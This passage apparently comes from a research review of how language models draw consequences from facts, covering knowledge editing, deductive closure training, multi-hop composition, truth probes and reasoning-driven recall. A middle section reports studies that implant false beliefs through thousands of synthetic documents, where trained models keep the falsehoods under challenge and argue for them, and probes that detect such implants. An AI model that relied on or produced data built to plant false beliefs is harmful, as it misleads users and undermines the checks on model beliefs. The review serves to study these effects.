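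Edited models that miss a consequence of the new fact usually don't repeat the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, abstained in 45% (with replies such as "a mystery") and gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the edits. For LLaMA, its average score was 29 percentage points higher than ROME's. The model could then draw consequences from text in the prompt, which is easier than drawing them from a fact stored in its weights.

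### Training on the consequences as well

Some consequences follow from a single statement. For example, if Karen Lawrence is Jennifer Lawrence's mother, then Jennifer is Karen's child. Berglund and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and called this the *reversal curse*. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on statements about celebrities' parents. The model then correctly answered 95.3% of questions in the direction of the training text, but only 2.2% in the reverse direction.

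Their explanation is that training makes the sentences in a text more probable without also making what those sentences imply more probable. Their remedy, *deductive closure training*, is to have the model write out the implications and then train it on those too.

1. Start with a seed statement, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
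3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, including the seed.
4. Find the most probable set of true and false labels in which a true seed makes all its implications true and all its contradictions false.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model generates the seed "spiders are insects" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives the implication "spiders have six legs" 0.2, and the contradicting statement "spiders have eight legs" 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) If the seed is true, the other two labels are fixed, and the score of the set is

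$$0.6\times0.2\times0.1=0.012.$$

If the seed is false, the other statements can keep their more probable labels, and the score is

$$0.4\times0.8\times0.9=0.288.$$

The method therefore rejects the seed and trains the model on "spiders have eight legs". When the seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its label at true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with the seed.

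Unlike REFLEX, deductive closure training is meant to change the answers the model gives on its own. These are the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Test | Comparison | With deductive closure training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging claims true or false | 71.7% (prompting only) | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE questions after 10 edits | 0.7% (fine-tuning on the edits) | 30.0% |
| MQuAKE questions after 1,000 edits | 4.1% (fine-tuning on the edits) | 15.4% |
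| Reversed questions about parents | 2.2% (fine-tuning) | 48.3% |
| Reversed questions, from description to person or the other way | 3.0% and 3.7% (fine-tuning) | 15.7% and 10.7% |

The gain on true and false claims, for which the model wrote its own seeds, comes less from logic than the method's name suggests. Training only on seeds that the model already rated as probably true gave 80.0%, and the margin of error overlaps with that of the full method. Seeds also account for most of the improvement on a test with 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The untrained model called both claims in a pair true 34.4% of the time. Training on seeds alone reduced this to 20.4%, and adding implications and contradictions reduced it only to 19.2%.

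The written implications clearly helped on the other tests. But the method trains the model on a consequence as another sentence, so a correct answer afterwards may be recall of that sentence. Like REFLEX, it also does not constrain the implications of a false statement, so it does little to reduce unsupported conclusions.

### Invented people with the same facts and different training

If training on combined facts taught a general skill, it should also help with people who appear only in separate statements. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a university, an employer and a few other attributes, as well as a friend and an enemy. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies, so they knew everything the models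 had read.

They divided the people into two groups. For the *held-out* people, the training text contained only separate facts, such as who Zinedine's closest friend is and when that friend was born. For the *exposed* people, it also contained statements combining two facts, such as the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so no held-out person appeared in a combined statement about someone else.

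Next, they fine-tuned the models to answer questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and the held-out people. The models had to answer directly, without writing down the friend's name. These are the results for a small model built like Llama 3.

| Extra text about exposed people | Exposed: one fact | Exposed: two facts | Held-out: one fact | Held-out: two facts |
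|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Combined facts, with the friend named | 97% | 2% | 92% | 2% |
| Combined facts, with the friend unnamed | 95% | 69% | 91% | 2% |
| The same, in a structured database format | 98% | 77% | 99% | 1% |

The bottom row gives the clearest comparison because the model knew the separate facts about both groups almost perfectly. It could still answer two-fact questions only about people who had appeared in combined statements. In some of the other conditions, the extra text crowded out the plain biographies, and the models forgot separate facts about held-out people.

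Naming the friend made the combined text useless by itself. If a sentence names Thierry before giving his birthday, a model can learn to predict the birthday from his name, but the test question names only Zinedine. Karmim and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that the sentences without the friend's name match the test more closely.

Even the 77% may not reflect reasoning. The model had never seen the test questions about these exposed people, but its earlier training text may have stated the combined fact in another form, in which case it could answer from memory. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts was only 1% or 2% for every group, which supports this reading. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts.

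They also conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary for this kind of inference, which is too strong a claim for a study of two kinds of relationship in models with under a billion parameters. OLMo 7B did combine a few pairs of facts when the subject and the answer never appeared together in its training text. But the same people and places may have appeared in other combined statements, which Yang and colleagues' filter would not have removed, so the OLMo result does not show whether such exposure is necessary.

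### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

The edits in MQuAKE insert a fact without any background. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted facts with a detailed background story and tested how thoroughly the model adopted them. Its 24 facts include the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The paper compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

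- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before a conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** The researchers split the story into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of MEMIT.
- **Synthetic documents:** A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and on 40,000 ordinary web texts.

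They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but did not mention it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify each reply as consistent with the false claim or the true one.

After being prompted with the implanted fact or trained on synthetic documents about it, the model usually used the fact in such tasks, though less reliably when the fact was absurd. Direct editing often changed one aspect of the fact without changing the rest. Using more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

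The rates leave out replies that the judge found ambiguous. For events after the end of the model's training data, they also leave out refusals, which made up about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to open questions and 50% of the original model's. Under the definitions used here, both count as failures to affirm, so the published rates are somewhat too high.

The documents also raise a problem for anyone who wants to measure inference. The background story behind them includes supporting evidence and possible consequences, so a model that answers a question about a consequence may have read the answer. Slocum and colleagues found that 40,000 varied documents and 40,000 paraphrases of the story worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents worked much better on consequences. They infer that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge.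 Varied documents may also just mention more consequences. (This fits the idea behind deductive closure training but does not replicate its gains, because the edited model did not choose a consistent set of statements to learn from.)

Some of the tested consequences are so remote that the model is unlikely to have simply recalled them. For instance, a model trained to accept a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. However, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed a model's attitude in answers to direct questions, but not in loosely related questions or practical tasks.

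### Plausible and absurd facts under challenge

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models under pressure. They told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

Prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact, and directly edited models also did poorly. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the implanted story. These models affirmed premises supporting the fact as well as the fact itself, but only because the training documents supplied those premises.

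Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested this on six facts by having Qwen3-32B write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. The model switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of replies. Training implanted facts in larger models, including GPT-4.1, at least as readily as in smaller ones.

Plausibility mattered more. The researchers sorted their facts into four groups.

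| Kind of fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The model accepts it, but often found it plausible beforehand |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | The model usually keeps it under challenge |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The model usually keeps it under challenge |
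| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model may use it but reject it under scrutiny |

The probability that the model gave the false answer before training predicted much of the variation in success on most measures (r² of nearly 0.6). The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

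Warnings in the documents had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. If asked, the model could recognise from the notice that a document was untrustworthy, but training on the documents still implanted all but the absurd facts about as well as without the notice. This resembles a missed conclusion, since the model could tell that the text was false but did not discount its content. However, it happened during training, when nobody had asked the model to judge the text. The model did not adopt a fact when it was trained on chats in which it was instructed to pretend that the fact was true.

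### Whether an implanted fact is stored like an ordinary one

A model might act on an implanted fact while still representing it as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it treats a statement as true. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they contradicted as false, both after prompting and after training on synthetic documents. The exceptions were mostly absurd facts.

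In a stricter test, however, probes could identify most of the implanted false facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to separate false facts from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject it had not trained on. For facts implanted with synthetic documents, the probes failed on all the events after the end of the training data and on three of the five earlier events, so only the most plausible implants looked the same as true facts.

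Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean that a model disbelieves the implanted fact. Their synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and one probe seemed to rely partly on signs that a statement was normal or hypothetical. Without precautions, a model trained on such documents may also bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. It often reveals the fact when asked whether it has any surprising beliefs.

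A model usually learns a fact from mentions scattered among billions of other sentences, whereas researchers added these facts late in training, through thousands of documents on one subject or a direct change to the weights. A model's success or failure with an implanted fact may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles facts it learned in the usual way. The biography experiment largely avoids this problem because its models learned all their facts in their initial training, but those models were tiny and their training data covered only invented people.

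## What models represent internally and what they say

A model that fails to affirm a premise may still store the fact in its weights. For example, a model might correctly name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but give a wrong name when asked who performed the song. This mismatch could have at least four explanations, and further tests could help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to see |
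|---|---|
| The model does not store the fact | No wording, hint or amount of reasoning brings out "John Lennon", and the model can't pick him from a list |
| The model stores the fact, but this question does not retrieve it | Another wording, more context or written reasoning brings out the right name |
| The model represents the right name while processing the question, but answers with another | Its internal activations on this very question favour "John Lennon" |
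| The model read the question differently | The wrong name fits another reading, such as a singer who covered the song, and a clearer question corrects it |

These tests overlap because a new wording might help either by prompting the model to retrieve the fact or by removing an ambiguity. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the original answer makes sense under another reading of the question. If no prompt brings out a fact, that does not prove the model lacks it, since a better hint might have worked. Only the third explanation involves a conflict between what the model represents at that moment and what it answers, and testing for it requires access to the model's activations.

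### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a statement is true. Researchers usually train the probe on statements they have labelled true or false, adjusting the weights until its outputs match the labels, then test it on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

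Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. Exactly one of them should be true. If the probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training reduces the average of

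$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is 0 when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the useless solution of giving every statement 0.5. A pair at 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The method uses coherence, which some philosophers treat as a condition of belief, to search for something that resembles belief. It cannot determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping true and false throughout leaves the penalty unchanged if the probabilities for each pair add up to 1.

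A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover information about truth from the activations, but not that the model uses this information to answer. An unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the model may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read.

### Features that go along with truth

A probe may detect something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Suppose each text in the training data mentions a person's opinion. That person will usually accept a statement or its negation but not both, so a probe for the person's opinion would satisfy the CCS objective just as well as a probe for truth. The same is true of a probe for what most people believe.

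Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made this objection precise in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). According to the summary in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), they proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with an identical penalty. In experiments, they also found that unsupervised probes failed to reveal knowledge when truth was not the most prominent feature of the data. Training probes on labelled data does not remove the problem. Schouten and colleagues also report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retrained two earlier kinds of probe, one of them supervised, and that neither worked on negated statements, even when the training data included some.

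*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising the activations before training, to stop CCS from picking up a prominent feature other than knowledge. Another response is to test probes on new subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple, uncontroversial statements and found that their probes transferred well from one dataset to another. They also shifted the model's activations along the direction they had found, which made the model more likely to classify a false statement as true. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because shifting a feature that the model did not use would not have that effect.

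However, a representation of what people commonly believe could also pass both tests, since a model might rely on it to answer. Schouten and colleagues concede this but argue that their results are useful whoever the apparent beliefs belong to. That seems reasonable for research on consistency, because a probe for common belief could still show whether a model connects a premise with a conclusion, though it would be weak evidence that the model itself treats either as true.

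### Why probes and answers disagree

Probes are often slightly more accurate than the model's own answers, so some researchers have suggested that models "know" the truth but say something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues examined this in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) by using labeled data to train linear probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK).

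| Dataset | GPT2-XL: answers | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: answers | GPT-J: probe | GPT-J: both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues divide the disagreements that could favour the probe into three kinds. In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. In *deception*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep this term for continuity with earlier work and make no claim about intentions. In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

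Most disagreements between the probe and the model were confabulation or heterogeneity. Suppose a model assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, and the probe assigns the right answer 0.55. The probe's answer counts as correct, but its low confidence is poor evidence that the model represented the fact internally. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy much better than the models' did, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this accounts for much of the probes' advantage. On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the model seldom contradicted each other with high confidence.

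Such contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the probe was also often wrong. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing, and the researchers used only one wording of the prompt. They think a better wording could substantially change these results, so some of the apparent deception may be due to how the prompt was worded.

Combining the model's answers with the probe's was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone. The models' answers must therefore have reflected information that the probe missed. Training also explains some of the probes' advantage over the models' answers, because the probes had trained on many labelled examples and the models had not. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct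 question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

### A conclusion with and without its premises

Liu and colleagues studied one statement at a time, so their results don't show whether a model's internal estimate of a conclusion depends on its premises. Schouten and colleagues tested this in two sizes of Llama 2 and in OLMo 7B, with and without training to follow instructions.

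One of their prompts starts with the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Two premises labeled as correct follow: New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December is during its winter. The last line, the *hypothesis*, labels a particular answer as correct. The premises support "December" and contradict "June". The researchers applied the probe to the hypothesis under five conditions, with the premises labeled as correct, labeled as incorrect, replaced with unrelated statements, replaced with random characters, or left out.

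The *premise effect* is the change in the hypothesis's probability when the prompt adds the premises and calls them correct. Four error scores express unwanted changes as multiples of this effect. In the invented example below, the probe assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.50 on its own and 0.80 after a supporting premise, so the premise effect is 0.30.

| Error | What precedes the hypothesis | What should happen | Example | Score |
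|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters | The probability stays at 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.3 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise | The probability stays at about 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| E3 | The premise, called incorrect | The probability does not rise above 0.50, if the model accepts what the text states | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| E4 | The premise, called incorrect | The probability is 0.80, as before, if the model relies on its own view of the premise | 0.56 | 0.8 |

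A low E3 means that the model follows the text, and a low E4 means that it ignores whether the text affirms or denies the premise. These policies are opposites, so the lowest possible total of the two scores is 1.

The table below gives results for Llama 2 7B on the science questions. Both probes are supervised, and the last column uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words "correct" and "incorrect".

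| | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported hypothesis, premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Supported hypothesis, premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Any hypothesis, no premises | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premises called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premises called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
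| E1 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| E2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| E3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| E4 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

On average, premises moved the hypothesis the right way, even for the probe trained without premises. So a direction that separates true from false in prompts without premises is also sensitive to premises when they appear.

The errors are large, however. When the probe was trained without premises, random characters changed the hypothesis's probability about as much as real premises did. The error score measures the size of a change but not its direction, and it is large whenever the real premises have little effect, so a high score does not mean that the random characters supported the right answer. Training the probe on prompts with premises roughly halved this error. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was not consistently better than the smaller one.

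Results were worse on a second dataset, SNLI, which contains statements about a picture the model cannot see. For instance, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". The most accurate probe of the same type, trained without premises, gave supported hypotheses an average score of 0.67 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.71 when the prompt called it incorrect. The dataset may be part of the problem, because the wording of an SNLI hypothesis often reveals whether the premise supports it.

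Schouten and colleagues found no layer where the probe judged hypotheses better than chance without also responding to the premises. They therefore found no evidence that the model first assesses a hypothesis by itself and then takes the premises into account. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. Such training seems to make a model more likely to accept what a prompt states, even against its own assessment. A test that puts the premises in the prompt may therefore reveal little about whether the model would affirm them on its own.

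The researchers then shifted the activations for each premise in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B towards the "false" end of the probe's direction, leaving the text unchanged. They shifted them by the average distance between true and false statements. Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model infers the hypothesis from what it represents about the premise. A shift that made all later text look false would have made both less probable.

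This is the best evidence here that a model's internal estimates of a premise and a conclusion are causally connected. But the connection was fairly weak. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, so the direction probably accounts for only part of the inference. The researchers also measured the effect with the same direction they had altered, so the result does not show how much the model's stated answer would change. The averages also do not show how often the model represented every premise as true and the conclusion as false, which would be the internal counterpart of a missed conclusion. Schouten and colleagues add that explaining such a case would require a probe for whether the model represents the premise as supporting the hypothesis.

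### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Many unsupported conclusions could be failures of recall. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store facts they do not produce. They posed roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared.

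One way to measure a model's knowledge of a fact is to compare every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the model's probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or internal, from a probe of the model's activations. *Hidden knowledge* is the amount by which the internal score does better on this measure than the best external one.

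One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them ordered 3 pairs correctly, ranking them by its probability of replying "True" ordered 5 correctly, and the probe ordered all 8 correctly. The researchers had added "Volvo Buses" themselves because Gemma never produced it in 1,000 samples.

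Averaged over the three models, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct wording of the answer had appeared and that the model gave it a probability below 0.01.

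These cases fit the third explanation, in which the model's answer differs from what it represents internally. But the researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could identify it, so the model may not have represented it while trying to answer. The probe had also trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, an advantage the external scores lacked. Some right answers will also rank first by chance. A random ranking would put one right answer ahead of four wrong ones a fifth of the time, although this is much less likely for questions with many different wrong answers.

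### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

Researchers cannot inspect the activations of most commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred from models' replies whether the models had stored a fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They gave each model the article's text up to the missing name, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. A model counted as having stored the fact if most of its gradable replies to either task were right.

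To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer four questions without that text, again getting most of the replies right for each. Two asked where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

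The standard for storage is easier to meet than the standard for recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for storage but all four for recall. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would appear to store 99% of the facts but recall only 66%, even though no test was harder than another. Real results are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, and part of the gap is probably real. GPT-5 met the standard on the two questions in the article's direction for only 82.9% of the facts it stored. The article's text may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

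Results also depend on the form of the question. GPT-5 met the standard on reversed questions for 74% of stored facts, nearly 9 percentage points lower than on direct questions. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. A study could therefore count the same conclusion as supported or unsupported depending on how it asked about the premise.

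By writing out their reasoning, the reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they did not seem to store. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts, since these questions need no intermediate steps.

### How reasoning helps recall

In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues looked for the cause of this improvement. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model's accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the model must have benefited from the extra computation even though the added text was meaningless.

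The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, except the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but failed when meaningless text of similar length replaced the facts. Across both sets of questions, supplying recalled facts this way worked better than meaningless text.

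Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained a false claim. On the first set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked claims were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions may produce both false claims and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question. Correct answers that followed a false claim may still have been supported, because the model may have mentioned the claim without relying on it.

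Training can also teach a model to state facts that it does not give when asked directly. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, gave a model a multi-hop question with a few related facts and trained it to add the missing ones. An unchanged copy of the original model then tried to answer the question. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 32.7% to 40.9%. A language model judged that over 80% of the added facts supplied a link that did not follow from the facts provided, and that more than half were facts the model could not produce when asked directly.

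This appears to strongly support the second explanation. A model that fails a question about a premise may still be able to write the premise down while working on the conclusion. However, the training rewarded an added fact only for leading to the right answer, so the model could also earn the reward by working out the answer first and then adding a statement that contained it.

### Whether the bridge entity appears on the way to the answer

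Multi-hop questions offer a more direct way to see whether a model uses a premise, because researchers can look for the bridge entity inside the network. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) did this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon. They copied the activations at "Imagine" into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever entity the activations represent. If the model wrote about Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present.

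The experiment used six models from the Llama and Pythia families and excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". The table compares correct answers with missed conclusions, giving the range across the six models.

| What the researchers could read from the activations | Correct answers | Missed conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the end of its description | 46–75% | 41–78% |
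| Final answer, at the end of the prompt | 71–86% | 33–65% |

In correct answers by Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 on average and the final answer at about layer 17. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they identify the bridge entity too late, because the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. The average timings support this only loosely, since the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes for four models but slightly earlier for the other two.

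A better test was to copy activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the missed conclusions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and picked the best. This result is also a reason for caution about the last row of the table. Copying activations into another prompt can give the model extra layers too, so the model may have worked out some of those final answers during the test.

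The bridge entity was unreadable in 25% to 54% of correct answers. The method may have missed it, or the model may have gone directly from the song to the spouse. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found evidence that Llama 3 3B sometimes computes the intermediate answer and sometimes skips it. They converted the activations at each layer into words, using the step that normally produces the model's output. When the model gave the Spanish antonym of an English word, the English antonym usually appeared first. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear.

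In 82% of examples, the trace of the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong. Its strength was only weakly related to accuracy and depended more on how the model represents the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well a single shift, applied to every film, would turn the model's representation of the film into its representation of the right year. The better such a shift worked for a task, the weaker the traces of intermediate answers (r² = 0.65). The researchers obtained similar results with a second way of reading the activations and when they altered the intermediate answers inside the model.

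Direct recall would explain an unsupported conclusion, since a model that goes straight from a film to a year doesn't need to be able to name the director, but neither study examined such conclusions. Biran and colleagues kept a correct answer only if the model could also name the bridge entity, and Khandelwal and Pavlick analysed only examples in which the model could answer every step. Their results show that models can reach an answer without a readable intermediate step when they can also supply the premises. To test whether direct recall produces unsupported conclusions too, researchers would have to look for the bridge entity in the internal representations of models that answer correctly but cannot name it when asked.
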